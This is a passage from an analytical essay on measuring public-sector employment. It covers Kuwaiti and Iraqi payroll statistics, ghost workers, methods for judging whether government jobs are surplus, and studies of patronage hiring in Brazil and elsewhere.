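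Using an early version, the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, found that the public sector accounts for about 32 per cent of paid employment in the countries covered, and that this share doesn't vary with a country's income. But paid employment leaves out the self-employed, who are most of the workforce in many poor countries, so poor states may still employ a much smaller share of all their workers than rich ones do.

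The dataset has many gaps. The edition described in the World Bank's *Worldwide Bureaucracy Indicators dashboard* (2019) covered 2000 to 2018 and contained 112,919 estimates. A complete table of 192 indicators for 202 countries over 19 years would have had about 737,000, so roughly 85 per cent of it was empty. A country has figures only for years with a usable survey, so following its payroll year by year usually requires another source. The World Bank updated the catalogue entry for the current edition in February 2025, so the data probably stop in 2024 at the latest and miss governments' most recent adoption of AI.

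The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, also publishes national figures on public employment, and it counts state-owned companies as part of the public sector. Many of its figures come from the same kind of labour force survey, so they have many of the same gaps.

Surveys are a particular problem in the Gulf. Bahrain normally interviews more than 8,000 households over a year, but has suspended field visits for 2026 until further notice, according to the Information & eGovernment Authority's *Labour Force Survey*. Household interviewers can also easily miss migrants who live in employer-provided housing. Government registers track Gulf payrolls better. Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development, for example, publishes monthly tables of government employees by sex and nationality.

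### Kuwait with a column for citizens

Kuwait's Central Statistical Bureau uses four sets of records to count employed people, according to the notes to the Gulf Research Center's *Kuwait*. The Civil Service Commission supplies records of public employees, and the Public Authority for Civil Information, which keeps the civil register, adds employees of public bodies that those records omit. Two other agencies supply records of private employees and domestic workers. The bureau defines people as employed if they worked in the past seven days or were temporarily absent, but a payroll record shows only that somebody holds a post.

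The newest complete breakdown is for the end of 2025 and leaves out soldiers. *441,200 Kuwaiti Employees* (Al-Hattab 2026), an article in the newspaper Al-Rai, gives the bureau's figures. The government employed 367,500 of the 441,200 Kuwaitis working in Kuwait, or 83.3 per cent. Of all 3.04 million workers in the country, it employed 482,200. That is 15.9 per cent, or about 21 per cent without domestic workers, which would make Kuwait's public sector look fairly ordinary.

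The share of all workers is also a bad guide to change. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, during the pandemic, it rose from 14.6 to 18.1 per cent. The government's staff grew by only about 7 per cent in that time, while the number of foreigners working in the country fell by 424,000. About two thirds of the rise in the share would have happened if the government had hired nobody. By the end of 2023 many foreigners had come back and the share was down to 16.3 per cent, although the government had more employees than ever.

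Counting citizens separately gives a much clearer picture. The Gulf Research Center's table of government staff begins in late 2014, but the number of Kuwaiti men rises by 11,000 in the next quarter and falls by nearly 10,000 in the one after, which looks more like a fault in the records than real hiring. The end of 2015 is a safer starting point. From then until March 2025, the government added 104,000 employees, all but about 1,200 of them Kuwaiti. The number of working Kuwaitis rose by 106,000 over the same period, so the government accounted for 97% of the net increase.

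In 2025 this pattern reversed. The number of foreigners in government rose from 98,300 to 114,700 in a year, while the number of Kuwaitis fell from 375,800 to 367,500. One possible reason is that the government has been taking citizenship away from people. A decree of December 2024 mainly affects foreign women who became Kuwaiti by marriage, and 2,500 women lost their citizenship in January 2025, according to Noria Research's *Citizenship Rent and GCC Development Models*. If a teacher loses her citizenship but keeps her job, she is now counted as a foreigner. The state needs her work as much as before but owes her less. It is unclear how many public employees this affected, so the whole shift should not be attributed to hiring.

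Foreigners still hold only about a quarter of Kuwait's government jobs. In the private sector, which supplies the government's contractors, they hold 96.4 per cent, according to the Global Payroll Association's *[Kuwait] Public-private employment divide persists* (2026). The state therefore relies on many foreigners who aren't on its payroll. Payroll figures for the United Arab Emirates call for the same caution.

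At the end of June 2026, 392,962 of 896,370 working Omanis, or 44 per cent, had government jobs, according to *Private sector drives job creation for Omanis* (Tridwip 2026). This seems to contradict Hertog's earlier finding that more than half of citizens work for the government everywhere in the Gulf except Bahrain. Oman may have changed since then, as private firms accounted for nearly all the new jobs in the year to June. But about 62,000 working Omanis were in neither the government nor the private total, and if all of them worked for other public bodies, the public share would be just over half.

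### How official Kuwaiti figures come to disagree

Kuwaiti newspapers have confused the share of working Kuwaitis whom the government employs with the Kuwaiti share of government staff. The Arab Times' *Kuwait's workforce grows by 3% amid expatriate labor surge* reported that Kuwaitis made up 83.8 per cent of government employees in March 2025, but that was the share of working Kuwaitis with government jobs. Kuwaitis made up 79 per cent of government staff. Al-Hattab seems to have made the reverse mistake, reporting the Kuwaiti share of government staff at the end of 2025, 76 per cent, as the share of working Kuwaitis with government jobs. A reader comparing the two articles would mistake the difference for a fall from 84 to 76 per cent in nine months. The IMF (2026) overstated government employment when it wrote that the state "employs nearly all Kuwaitis", though it also warned that Kuwait's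 statistical capacity had weakened further from a low base.

Even with the right percentage, the answer depends on the register:

| Count | Working Kuwaitis | In government | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical bureau, March 2025 | 450,233 | 377,232 | 83.8% |
| Statistical bureau, end of 2025 | 441,200 | 367,500 | 83.3% |
| Insured Kuwaitis, March 2026 | 435,600 | 322,100 | 73.9% |
| The same, with state-owned oil companies | 435,600 | 342,300 | 78.6% |
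| Civil register, June 2026 | 495,697 | 397,165 | 80.1% |

The figures for insured Kuwaitis come from *47.6 Per Cent of Citizens Work in Three Private-Sector Activities* (Al-Hattab, 2026). They are probably best compared with those for June 2025, when The Times Kuwait reported 327,967 Kuwaitis in government, or 73.1 per cent of those working. By that comparison, the number in government fell by about 6,000. Comparing them with the bureau's total for March 2025 would instead suggest a fall of 55,000 in a year.

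The civil register contains many more working Kuwaitis than the bureau's database does. *3.044 Million People in the Kuwaiti Labour Market* (Ibrahim, 2026) gives the bureau's count for the end of June 2026 as 431,385, which is 64,000 fewer than the register's figure for the same day. For the end of 2025, the Arab Times (2026) reported 525,500 government employees, 43,000 more than the bureau did. The bureau excludes soldiers, which may explain part of these gaps. The Arab Times article also described the number of working Kuwaitis as rising from 449,588 to 493,400. The lower number is the bureau's count for the end of 2024, so the increase appears to come from switching sources. By the bureau's count, the number fell by about 8,400 during 2025.

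Every count puts the government's share of working Kuwaitis between 73 and 84 per cent, so the basic finding holds. But because the counts differ, a small change in that share is hard to trust unless both figures come from the same register.

### Iraq, where nobody agrees on the total

Al-Mawlawi (2019) writes in *Public payroll expansion in Iraq* that the country's payroll "has grown unchecked since 2003" along with its oil wealth. A 2018 post on a London School of Economics blog put the budgeted staff of the Kurdistan Region at just over 682,000, or nearly 24 per cent of the Iraqi public sector, which implies about 2.9 million public employees nationwide. The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported a total of 4,074,697 under the budget law for 2023 to 2025, an increase of about 40 per cent in five years. Some of the increase may not be new hiring, because a budget total also rises when a government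 moves people from temporary contracts to permanent posts.

Counts since then differ by well over a million. In Shafaq News' *Iraq directs $6B monthly to cover salaries for 10+ million citizens* (2025), a member of parliament's finance committee put the number of employees at 4.2 million. Four months later, an economic development expert put it at 5.6 million in Shafaq News' *One minute, $470K* (2025). In 964media's *62% of Iraq's 4 million state employees work in security sector*, the acting planning minister said there were close to 4 million, 62 per cent of them in security. If he is right about that share, Iraq has only about 1.5 million civilian public employees, and that is the number to compare with Kuwait's.

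Rudaw also estimated the number of new employees from spending. The budget law set aside 47.2 trillion dinars a year for salaries, and in 2024 the government spent 60 trillion. Rudaw divided the difference by the average salary and concluded that there were about 1.1 million new employees, leaving aside promotions and pay adjustments. But a 27 per cent rise in average pay would have cost as much without any new recruits, and the finance committee's later figure of 4.2 million is hard to reconcile with a million of them.

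Published figures for the wage bill differ. In August 2026 the finance minister put the monthly salary bill at about 7.7 trillion dinars, Rudaw reported. But the finance ministry's accounts, also reported by Rudaw, show employees' wages of 30.7 trillion for the first six months of the year, or about 5.1 trillion a month. The minister's figure probably includes pensions and welfare, because the finance committee had earlier given a figure of nearly 8 trillion a month for 4.2 million employees, more than 3 million pensioners and 3 million people on welfare. According to Rudaw, employees' wages made up 54 per cent of state spending in those six months, while "salaries and related payments" made up around 85 per cent.

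### Ghost workers and double salaries

Part of the disagreement may come from names that shouldn't be on the payroll. In Shafaq News' *Iraqi state does not know the actual count of its employees* (2020), the member of parliament Nada Shaker Jawdat said "there is no official or accurate statistic" of public employees and blamed ghost workers, fictitious employees and people who draw two salaries.

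Suppose two ministries have 1,000 payroll entries between them. Sixty are for ghost workers, who have died, left or never existed. Another 40 are second salaries for people already on the other ministry's payroll. The two ministries then employ 900 people. Each ministry can find its own ghost workers by checking who works there, but neither can find the double salaries without seeing the other's payroll.

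The cheapest check uses identity numbers. Auditors combine the payroll files of every ministry and look for duplicate numbers, then compare the rest with the civil register to find people who have died and numbers that were never issued. The check fails if a corrupt manager has used the identity of a real person who either doesn't know about it or receives part of the salary.

In a biometric audit, employees have to appear in person and give fingerprints or a scan of the face or iris. Auditors suspend the pay of those who don't turn up, and software compares each print or scan with all the others to find people enrolled under two names. With 682,000 employees, as in Kurdistan, that means about 233 billion comparisons. Even if the software wrongly matched only one pair in a billion, it would flag about 230 pairs of innocent people, so auditors have to check the matches by hand. They also have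 to allow for employees who were ill or abroad on the day.

Kurdistan introduced biometric records to deal with both problems, but according to the blog post, its budgeted workforce had not fallen since 2016. The check may still have caught people, because a budget counts posts. When auditors remove a ghost, the post stays in the budget, vacant, until somebody abolishes it or a real person fills it. The number of names removed, which governments like to announce, can therefore be a poor guide to how much the payroll has shrunk.

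Ghost employees do no work, so any estimate of functional dependence should exclude them. Their salaries may still belong in an estimate of political dependence, because somebody collects the money. If an army commander collects it and the ruler is afraid to audit him, the salaries are part of what the ruler pays for the commander's loyalty.

Surveys offer a rough check on payroll counts, because they leave out ghost workers and count a person with two government salaries only once. If a payroll has far more names than a good survey finds public employees, even after allowing for soldiers and others the interviewers missed, ghost workers and double salaries are a likely reason. An audit that removes these entries can make the total drop sharply in a year when nobody left, which would mislead anyone following the payroll over time. Governments can avoid this by publishing the old and corrected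 counts for the same date and measuring later changes only from the corrected one.

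## Testing whether the work is needed

After auditors remove ghost workers from a payroll, some of the real employees who remain may still hold surplus jobs. The most direct test would be to leave a post empty and see whether anyone missed the work. Governments seldom do this on purpose, so researchers look for indirect evidence, such as how many people a similar place employs or how much work comes in. Estimates of overstaffing can differ widely for the same office. Attendance and pay are weak evidence of overstaffing, though people often cite them as proof.

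### Southern Italy compared with the North

One approach is to find a similar place and assume that it employs the right number of people. Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno (2001), in *Redistribution Through Public Employment*, did this for the South of Italy, with the North as the benchmark. Both have the same national government and nearly identical public salaries, but the South is much poorer. In 1995 its unemployment rate was 21 per cent, against 6.7 per cent in the North. Alesina and colleagues asked how much smaller the southern public wage bill would be if the state hired and paid people there as it did in the North. They called the difference a subsidy, and calculated its share of the wage bill as

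Q + (1 − Q)P

Q is the share of southern public jobs in excess of the northern level, and P is the share of a southern public salary above a benchmark salary. The subsidy therefore includes the whole salary for each excess job and the part of every other salary that is above the benchmark.

Living costs were lower in the South, so the same salary bought more there. From this gap, and separately from a comparison of public and private pay, Alesina and colleagues put P at 11 to 18 per cent. Q was harder to estimate, because "the northern level" can mean several things:

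| Northern ratio applied to the South | Share of southern public jobs above it |
|---|---|
| Public employees per resident | 19.6% |
| Per member of the labour force | 32.2% |
| Per unit of consumption | 37.6% |
| Per person in work | 43.5% |
| Per unit of regional output | 54.9% |

They also used data on 43 northern provinces to predict the public share of employment from features such as income, age structure and urbanisation, then applied the prediction to the South. This put Q at 38 to 43 per cent, though the prediction explained less than a fifth of the variation among the northern provinces. At the midpoints of this range and the range for P, the subsidy is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.145, or about half of the southern wage bill. The extreme values give about 30 to 65 per cent.

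This does not mean that half of southern public employees had nothing to do. Public employees per resident is probably the best of these ratios for judging whether jobs are needed, since residents use the schools and hospitals. The surplus is more than twice as large when measured against the number of people in work, mostly because the South had so few private jobs. If a southern car factory closed, the surplus on this second measure would grow without any change in the public sector.

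Even the 19.6 per cent includes many needed jobs. The South had one more public employee per 100 residents than the North, and education and research staff made up about three quarters of the difference. But the South also had more children, and its primary classes were slightly larger, with 18.0 pupils against 16.2 in the North. Alesina and colleagues count the extra teachers as redistribution, which is reasonable because they are asking who gets the money, but those teachers still had full classes to teach. Surplus jobs seem more likely in public administration in the narrow sense, where the South had 0.87 staff per 100 residents and the North 0.64. Matching the northern rate would have meant cutting about a quarter of those southern jobs.

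The method also assumes that the North has no surplus jobs. If a share s of northern jobs is surplus, the southern surplus becomes 1 − (1 − Q)(1 − s). With Q at 41 per cent, a northern surplus of 20 per cent would raise the southern one to 53 per cent. If the North instead needed 10 per cent more staff than it had, the southern surplus would fall to 35 per cent. The comparison can't measure s, which is a serious problem in the Gulf, where the natural comparison is with neighbouring monarchies that also hired on a mass scale. Kuwait could look normally staffed next to Qatar even if both had twice as many public employees as they needed.

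### Counting the work

Another approach is to compare the number of staff with the amount of work they do. Alesina and colleagues found that the South had about five times as many tax inspectors as the North for each lira of tax, and ten times as many postal workers for each letter sent. Both measures are crude. Southerners were poorer and, by every indicator, evaded more tax, so an inspector there would have collected less for the same effort. Postal workers also deliver letters, and the count of letters sent from a region leaves out those delivered there from elsewhere.

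A fairer count weights each case by how long it should take. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, used such a count for 494 offices of Italy's social security agency, which handle claims for pensions, unemployment benefit and similar payments. The agency sets a standard time for each type of claim. If a pension claim should take two hours and a maternity claim half an hour, an office that settles 100 pension claims and 400 maternity claims has done 400 hours of standard work. Dividing this by the number of full-time-equivalent staff gives output per worker.

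*Regional Differences in Public-Sector Productivity and Managerial Talent* (Fenizia, 2024) found that, by this measure, northern and central offices were only 1.5 to 3 per cent more productive than southern ones between 2011 and 2017, although output per worker in the whole economy was 20 to 30 per cent higher in the North and Centre. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that southern offices are full of idle staff, but it doesn't refute the older study. The newer study covers one agency, which evens out the workload by telling offices with little work to take claims from busier ones. A hiring freeze had also begun in 2008, under which agencies could hire one person for every four who left.

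The differences within regions are much larger. An office near the top of the range did more than twice as much work per employee as one near the bottom, though part of this variation was seasonal. A researcher who used the top offices as the benchmark would conclude that the bottom ones had more than twice the staff they needed, but managers account for some of the difference. The agency rotates its managers, so Fenizia could observe what happened when a better one took over an office. Older employees tended to retire, and the office maintained its output and quality without replacing them or giving others more overtime. The retired employees' jobs had apparently been surplus, or had become so under the new manager, so whether a job is needed can depend on who runs the office.

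Health planners use similar arithmetic to decide how many people to employ. The method in WHO's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition* starts from a health worker's workload and a time standard for each activity. Suppose a clinic receives 12,000 visits a year, each visit should take 20 minutes, and a nurse has 1,600 hours a year for patients. The clinic then needs 2.5 nurses. With a 10-minute standard it would need half as many, so the result depends as much on the standard as on the number of visits.

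Many governments also use staffing norms, which fix how many people each type of facility should have. Staffing can be below the norm even where workloads are light. In *Human resource challenges in health systems*, Sheffel, Andrews and colleagues (2024) analysed surveys of 8,916 health facilities in ten African countries. In every country, average staffing in health centres and health posts was less than half of the official norm, which suggests a severe shortage. Yet in the nine countries with usable data, 43 per cent of facilities saw fewer than five outpatients a day for each health worker who held consultations. The average in Nigeria was 2.8, while a worker who saw one patient every half hour would see 16 in an eight-hour shift.

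These facilities may have needed all their staff even though caseloads were low. Half of the health centres and health posts had one clinical worker or none. If a village's only nurse sees three patients a day, abolishing her job leaves the village without a nurse. Patients may also stay away because the care is poor. In tests with standard cases, the health workers gave both the right diagnosis and the right treatment only 56 per cent of the time. Better-trained staff might attract enough patients to fill the day.

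Workload counts also miss work that is hard to measure. In *Value is hard to find in a fossilised public sector*, the economist Al Ubaydli gives the example of an immigration officer, whose job is to process visitors' paperwork and keep out people who pose a threat. Only the paperwork is easy to measure. If a study set its time standard by the fastest officers, it might classify the careful ones as surplus.

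The opposite error is to assume that a busy official must be doing needed work. Suppose an official stamps every file after a colleague has checked it. He handles 80 files a day and often stays late, so any workload study would find him fully employed. To test whether the stamp is useful, his ministry could skip it for a random half of the files for three months and see whether more mistakes got through in those files. If not, his job would be surplus.

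Oil states may have more of this work than most. Income from natural resources ought to let people work less, but according to *A curse on leisure* (2024), recent data from many countries suggest the opposite. The paper's tentative explanation is that policymakers under flawed institutions may favour employment over leisure. If that is right, long hours in a Gulf ministry would be poor evidence that the work is needed.

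An official review of a ministry can deal with this problem by asking what the work is for before measuring how long it takes. Reviewers list what each unit produces and find out who uses it. They then drop the tasks with no users and apply time standards to the rest. But most of their information comes from the people whose jobs are at stake. A director with 300 staff has little reason to report that 200 would be enough, and a minister who hired the other 100 to prevent unrest may not want to hear it.

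In March 2026 Kuwait had an unplanned test of what its ministries could do with far fewer people at work. Because of a regional emergency, its Civil Service Commission limited the staff reporting for work to 30 per cent of each government body's workforce, according to the Arab Times' *No fingerprint for those exempted from duty* (2026). Each body decided which staff it needed. People Matters' *'Work to continue at no more than 30% capacity'* reports that public services were to continue with adjusted hours, and that bodies could ask for a higher limit.

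Kuwait's 30 per cent limit does not show that the other 70 per cent of public jobs are surplus. Government bodies could rotate their staff or let them work from home, so more than 30 per cent may have worked in any given week. Some tasks can also wait a month but not a year. The limit was a general rule, with separate arrangements for bodies in special circumstances, not an estimate of how many people each body needed. Researchers could still learn something about minimum staffing from the episode if the government published how many people each body called in and which services slowed down.

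### Who turns up

Researchers measure absence by visiting workplaces unannounced. In the surveys that Sheffel and colleagues used, interviewers listed a health facility's staff, picked up to ten at random, and came back to see which of those due at work were there. On average, 34.7 per cent were absent, ranging from 13.8 per cent in Tanzania to 53.8 per cent in Kenya. An earlier survey of several developing countries, by Chaudhury and colleagues, put absence at about 20 per cent for teachers and nearly 40 per cent for health workers.

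Even if clinics stay open with a third of their health workers absent on an ordinary day, it is unlikely that a third of the workers are surplus. Only 3.9 per cent of health workers were absent without authorisation. Others were ill, on leave or in training, or were working away from the clinic, visiting patients.

*The Effect of Absenteeism and Clinic Protocol on Health Outcomes*, by Goldstein, Graff Zivin and colleagues, shows how much patients can need a health worker who is absent. It followed nearly 600 pregnant women who came to a rural clinic in western Kenya for antenatal care. The one nurse qualified to test them for HIV was absent on about 9 per cent of clinic days. The women who first came on those days were much like the others, so the comparison comes close to an experiment. Those who came when the nurse was absent were nearly 60 percentage points less likely to be tested for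 HIV at any time in their pregnancy, and 13 points less likely to give birth in a hospital or health centre, where birth is safest.

The clinic was supposed to offer the test again at later visits, but it had no reliable way of finding the women who had missed it. So the nurse's absence is evidence of bad management in a clinic that needed her. If anything, it suggests that the clinic should have trained a second person to do the test. A government that treated absent employees as surplus and abolished their jobs would have made every day at this clinic like the 9 per cent of days when the nurse was absent.

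In the Gulf, much of the evidence on attendance comes from fingerprint scanners. The Arab Times (2024) reported that in August 2024 Kuwait added a third daily scan, which employees must give during the third hour of their shift to prove they haven't left. In 2016 staff at a municipal office in the Saudi city of Madinah complained about having to scan five times a day, according to Gulf Business' *Saudis angered by accusations of working an hour a day*. Such rules suggest that managers suspect people of leaving during their shifts, but they don't show how many do. Nor does a scan show whether someone in the building is working.

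Long absences are better evidence of whether a job is needed. The Arab Times (2024) reported that Kuwait's Civil Service Commission had found several education ministry employees and supervisors who had not registered their attendance. The newspaper took this to mean that they had not worked for months. The commission criticised the ministry for taking no action, such as docking their pay. If the missing people included classroom teachers, someone must have covered for them or children went untaught, and the jobs were needed. If a supervisor stayed away for months and nobody noticed, that job may well have been surplus. Attendance records can't distinguish the two cases, but asking colleagues a few questions could.

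In a televised discussion in October 2016, the Saudi civil service minister, Khaled Alaraj, said that the time civil servants worked each day "doesn't even exceed an hour" and that this was "based on studies", CNN (2016) reported. He named no studies, so nobody can check whom the figure covered or what counted as work, and it shouldn't go into any estimate of surplus jobs. It can't be true of the whole payroll, because most teachers and nurses could hardly work so little without somebody complaining. Many Saudis called it an exaggeration. The evidence supports little more than the view of a legal adviser quoted by Gulf Business, who found the remark insulting but agreed that productivity in government departments was very low.

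### What pay and waiting lists can show

When a job pays much more than its holder could earn elsewhere, part of the salary is effectively a gift. Alesina and colleagues found that, among full-time employees with similar education and experience, those in the public sector earned about 12.5 per cent more than those in the private sector in the North of Italy, and 26 per cent more in the South. Al Ubaydli reports that Bahrainis in public jobs earned about 55 per cent more than those in private ones between 2000 and 2010. Differences in education and experience may explain part of that gap, so it isn't directly comparable with the Italian figures.

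A long waiting list suggests that the whole package is generous, including benefits that don't appear in the salary. In the same television discussion, Alaraj said that his ministry had more than a million job applicants, of whom 200,000 already worked in the private sector and would accept a pay cut to leave it. For these people, job security or easier work must have been worth more than the lost pay, which a wage comparison alone would not show. But applying is easy, so the list probably includes many people who are not seriously waiting.

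High pay and long queues for public jobs are better evidence of how much rulers give their employees than of how little those employees do, and neither can be used to count surplus jobs. If a nurse in southern Italy earns 26 per cent more than she would in a private hospital, removing the premium would save about a fifth of her salary, but the ward would still need her. A clerk with no work to do might earn no premium. Premiums can even help the state get needed work done, as Robinson and Verdier's argument about generous salaries implies.

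A queue of applicants has some bearing on functional dependence because it affects how quickly a government can replace people. If thousands of qualified accountants are waiting for a post, the finance ministry can easily replace a few of those it has. If most applicants are graduates without the right training, the queue helps much less.

### An office of 1,000 people

A hypothetical business-licensing office shows what to do when two benchmarks disagree. The office employs 1,000 full-time staff and serves a region of 2 million people. A similar region employs 42.5 licensing staff per 100,000 residents. At that rate, the office would need 850 people, and 150 of its jobs would be surplus.

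The other benchmark is workload. The office receives 550,000 applications a year, and each should take 1.5 hours, which makes 825,000 hours of work. If each employee works 1,500 hours a year, the office needs 550 people and has 450 surplus jobs, three times the number from the first method.

It is better to find out why the methods differ than to take the average, 300, which would hide the disagreement. Suppose reviewers learn that a tenth of the licensing jobs in the other region are surplus too. That would lower the first estimate of needed staff from 850 to 765. Suppose they also find that 150 employees inspect shops and restaurants, which is needed work that the count of applications leaves out. Adding them would raise the second estimate from 550 to 700. If a trial then shows that 0.3 of the 1.5 hours spent on each application goes on a second check that catches nothing, dropping that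 check would mean that processing applications would take 440 people instead of 550, and the whole office would need 590.

| Method | Staff needed | Surplus jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff per resident | 850 | 150 |
| The same, corrected for surplus jobs in the other region | 765 | 235 |
| Applications at standard times | 550 | 450 |
| The same, with inspectors added | 700 | 300 |
| The same, without the second check | 590 | 410 |

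The reviewers should publish the original range of 150 to 450 surplus jobs with the benchmark behind each figure, then the corrected range of 235 to 410 with the evidence for each correction. A reader who thinks the second check is worth keeping can then use 300 instead of 410. In later years, the reviewers should repeat both methods, because switching from the first to the second would make it look as if 300 more jobs had become surplus.

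If 200 of the staff were absent during a surprise visit, their absence alone should not change any of these estimates. The reviewers would first have to find out what work the absent staff did and whether anyone was waiting for it.

Minimum staffing would probably be much lower than any of these figures, because renewals and most inspections can wait a few weeks in an emergency.

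## Testing whether hiring was political

If 300 of the licensing office's 1,000 jobs are surplus, politics need not be the reason. Managers may have kept people on after there was no more work for them. The governor's friends could also hold half of the 700 needed jobs and do them well. Finding out how the staff got their jobs requires separate evidence. The best evidence comes from Brazil, where researchers can match public payrolls to the names of people who helped a politician win.

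### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Counting how many of a mayor's supporters hold public jobs would be misleading, because politically active people often work for the state anyway. Among Brazilians who ran for a local council and appear in the country's formal employment records for 1997 to 2014, 68.6 per cent held a public job at some point, compared with 18.6 per cent of other workers. Some presumably became public employees before they entered politics.

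Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020), in *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, avoided this problem by comparing supporters of mayors who barely won with supporters of candidates who barely lost. They used tax numbers to link the employment records to about two million people who had run for municipal councils or donated to campaigns, then selected the elections in which the winner and runner-up finished within five percentage points of each other. Luck largely decides a contest that close, so the two groups of supporters should be alike in everything except whether their candidate won. In the years before the election, they did hold public jobs at nearly the same rate.

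In the four years after the election, 22.5 per cent of the losers' supporters had a public job. Backing the winner raised the chance of having one by 10.5 percentage points, or 47 per cent. The increase was 12.4 points for council candidates and 6.7 points for donors, not counting seats on the council itself.

Most of the gain came from jobs that mayors can fill as they like. Brazil fills about 70 per cent of its public jobs by competitive examination. Supporting the winner roughly doubled the chance of holding a job that required no examination, from 6.8 to 14 per cent. The chance of holding one that required an examination rose less, from 15.7 to 19 per cent. Part of that rise may be due to cheating, and supporters may also have applied more often. Brazilian journalists have exposed officials who leaked answers or altered the list of successful candidates. Supporters gained no state or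 federal jobs, which mayors don't control.

Colonnelli and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for the hiring. One was that mayors prefer people who share their beliefs. But candidates who had recently switched parties gained nearly as much as loyal ones, and supporters of the same party in neighbouring towns gained practically nothing. The other was that mayors know their own supporters well and pick the good ones. A later mayor would then have had reason to keep them, but supporters' public employment fell sharply after their party lost the next election. Neither test is conclusive, but together they make a trade of jobs for support the most likely explanation.

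The study provides much less evidence about how many public jobs are patronage jobs. It covers about 77 supporters per election from both sides. If half of them backed the winner, a gain of 10.5 points comes to about four jobs per municipality, and some of that gap may come from the new mayor dismissing the loser's supporters. Four is certainly too low for all patronage, since it leaves out canvassers, relatives and ordinary party members. In 2012 the mayor of one city, Jundiaí, improperly filled more than 300 posts with people whose work did not fit the legal category. Still, patronage could greatly affect each supporter's chance of a public job without changing the payroll much. Colonnelli and colleagues leave open whether it makes the bureaucracy too large.

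The study also cannot separate needed jobs from surplus ones. Supporters of the winner were nearly three times as likely to hold a managerial post, but also 13 per cent more likely to work in skilled front-line jobs such as teaching and nursing. In 2015 a prosecutor accused the mayor of Belo Jardim of illegally hiring 574 teachers on temporary contracts. Even if the hiring was political, many of those teachers presumably had classes to teach.

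Matching payrolls to party supporters also misses favouritism that has nothing to do with parties. In the Brazilian data, a manager's cousin who belongs to no party would look like an ordinary recruit. Hassan, Larreguy and Russell (2024), in *Who Gets Hired*, point out that politicians want to hire partisans, while the managers under them want to hire their own close contacts. Hassan and colleagues examined all the payroll records of Kenyan local governments from 2004 to 2013 and found both kinds of bias, concentrated in different kinds of job.

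### Are political hires worse at the work?

In Brazil, connections helped unqualified people most. Among council candidates without a university degree, backing the winner more than doubled the chance of holding a public job that required one, from 4.6 to 11.5 per cent. Among candidates with a degree, it raised the chance by 5.4 points from a base of about 40 per cent. Having a degree therefore still made far more difference than having a connection.

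Colonnelli and colleagues got a similar result when they measured ability by earlier private-sector pay. The gain from backing the winner was 38 per cent smaller for candidates in the top third of earners than for those in the bottom third. This is weaker evidence, because only 27 per cent of the candidates had private-sector experience before the election, and pay in a job such as shop work is a poor guide to how well someone would do a job such as running a school.

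These measures show who got the jobs, but an underqualified person may still work hard. For evidence on performance, Colonnelli and colleagues cite research by Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco, also on Brazilian municipalities. When the governing party changed, pupils' test scores fell and some of the education staff were replaced by less competent people. This is consistent with political hires doing worse. But replacing school staff is disruptive even if the newcomers are good, so part of the fall might have happened under any hiring system.

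Brollo, Forquesato and Gozzi (2017), in *To the Victor Belongs the Spoils*, studied registered party members in Brazil instead of candidates and donors, and their results were more favourable to political hires. They too found that members of the winning party got more public jobs, but they found no significant evidence that the less able members benefited most. The results may differ because mayors owe more to people who ran or paid for a campaign, and so are more willing to overlook their shortcomings. Brollo and colleagues' result concerns ability rather than performance, so it shows only that political hiring need not bring in less able people.

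Politicians who defend their discretion over hiring argue that it lets them choose people whose competence and motivation an examination would miss, as Colonnelli and colleagues explain in an article for VoxEU. This must sometimes be true. A mayor who wants a clinic open by the next election may choose a director she trusts, and the director, who could lose the job if the mayor loses, has good reason to get it open. The Brazilian evidence suggests this isn't what usually happens, but doesn't rule it out for particular jobs. The top posts in an administration may require both loyalty and competence. Mamshae (2025), in *Between Merit and Patronage*, studies how the two combine in the appointment of directors general in Iraqi Kurdistan.

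How officials were hired may also affect whether they would ever refuse to do their jobs. *On mechanisms of meritocratic recruitment*, which uses fourteen years of data from many countries, finds support for the idea that merit hiring improves government by bringing in more competent people and by giving officials different incentives from politicians, which helps them resist improper pressure. If so, a ruler who replaces independent officials with loyal ones depends on just as many people as before but has less reason to fear that they will stop work. Neither a payroll count nor an estimate of minimum staffing would show this change.

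### Hiring around elections and booms

Researchers who can't link employees to politicians can sometimes use the timing of hiring and departures instead. In Brazilian municipalities, both jump around local elections. Timing alone is weak evidence of political hiring, since a new mayor may be hiring to keep a promise of more clinics. The jumps are particularly large for council candidates and donors, which is stronger evidence. Among municipalities where the governing party had just lost, those with more patronage also had more turnover, though the relationship was fairly weak.

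A rise in the price of oil or metals is also useful because few local politicians can influence a world price. If hiring follows the price, the extra money is probably the cause. The same goes for a change in national law that sends money to some places and not to others. Mata Lorenzo (2022), in *Essays on Oversized Public Employment and Rentier States*, used such a change in Peru, where a 2004 reform sharply increased mining revenue for municipalities that produce minerals. She compared changes in employment between 2003 and 2011 in these municipalities and in others. The producing municipalities took on significantly more staff, mostly on temporary contracts, and the new employees were mainly manual workers and political appointees.

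Mata Lorenzo concludes that the hiring was partly a way of sharing out money and was "likely clientelistic", meaning that politicians gave jobs in exchange for support. The mix of jobs fits that explanation, but it also fits a building programme. A town that suddenly has money for roads needs labourers only until the roads are finished, and it may need more senior staff to run the projects. One of her own results counts against the political explanation. In theory, politicians should find it easier to trade jobs for support where inequality is high, yet municipalities with high inequality did not increase employment as their mining revenue grew.

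Data on what the new employees produced would help. Suppose two towns each hire 60 street cleaners after the mining money arrives. In one, the number of streets cleaned every week rises from 200 to 320, and the town also buys carts and lorries. In the other, the number stays at 200 and the only extra spending is on wages. The first town has probably expanded a service, while the second has probably created surplus jobs. But the first mayor may have given all 60 jobs to people who campaigned for him, and the second may have chosen workers by lottery. The number of streets cleaned is therefore evidence about whether the town needed the workers. To find out whether the mayor favoured his supporters, a researcher would need the names of the people hired.

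Mata Lorenzo also compared 138 countries over 23 years. In democracies, higher resource income generally went with more public employment, as the theory of booms and patronage predicts. In the average autocracy it went with less, which she attributes to rulers' greater ability to pay for repression. This doesn't quite contradict Ali and Elbadawi's finding that public wage bills rise with resource income, because a government can raise pay without hiring anyone. But the average covers very different kinds of regime, including Gulf autocracies with large public payrolls, so a researcher shouldn't expect every oil-rich autocrat to respond to a boom as the Gulf monarchs have.

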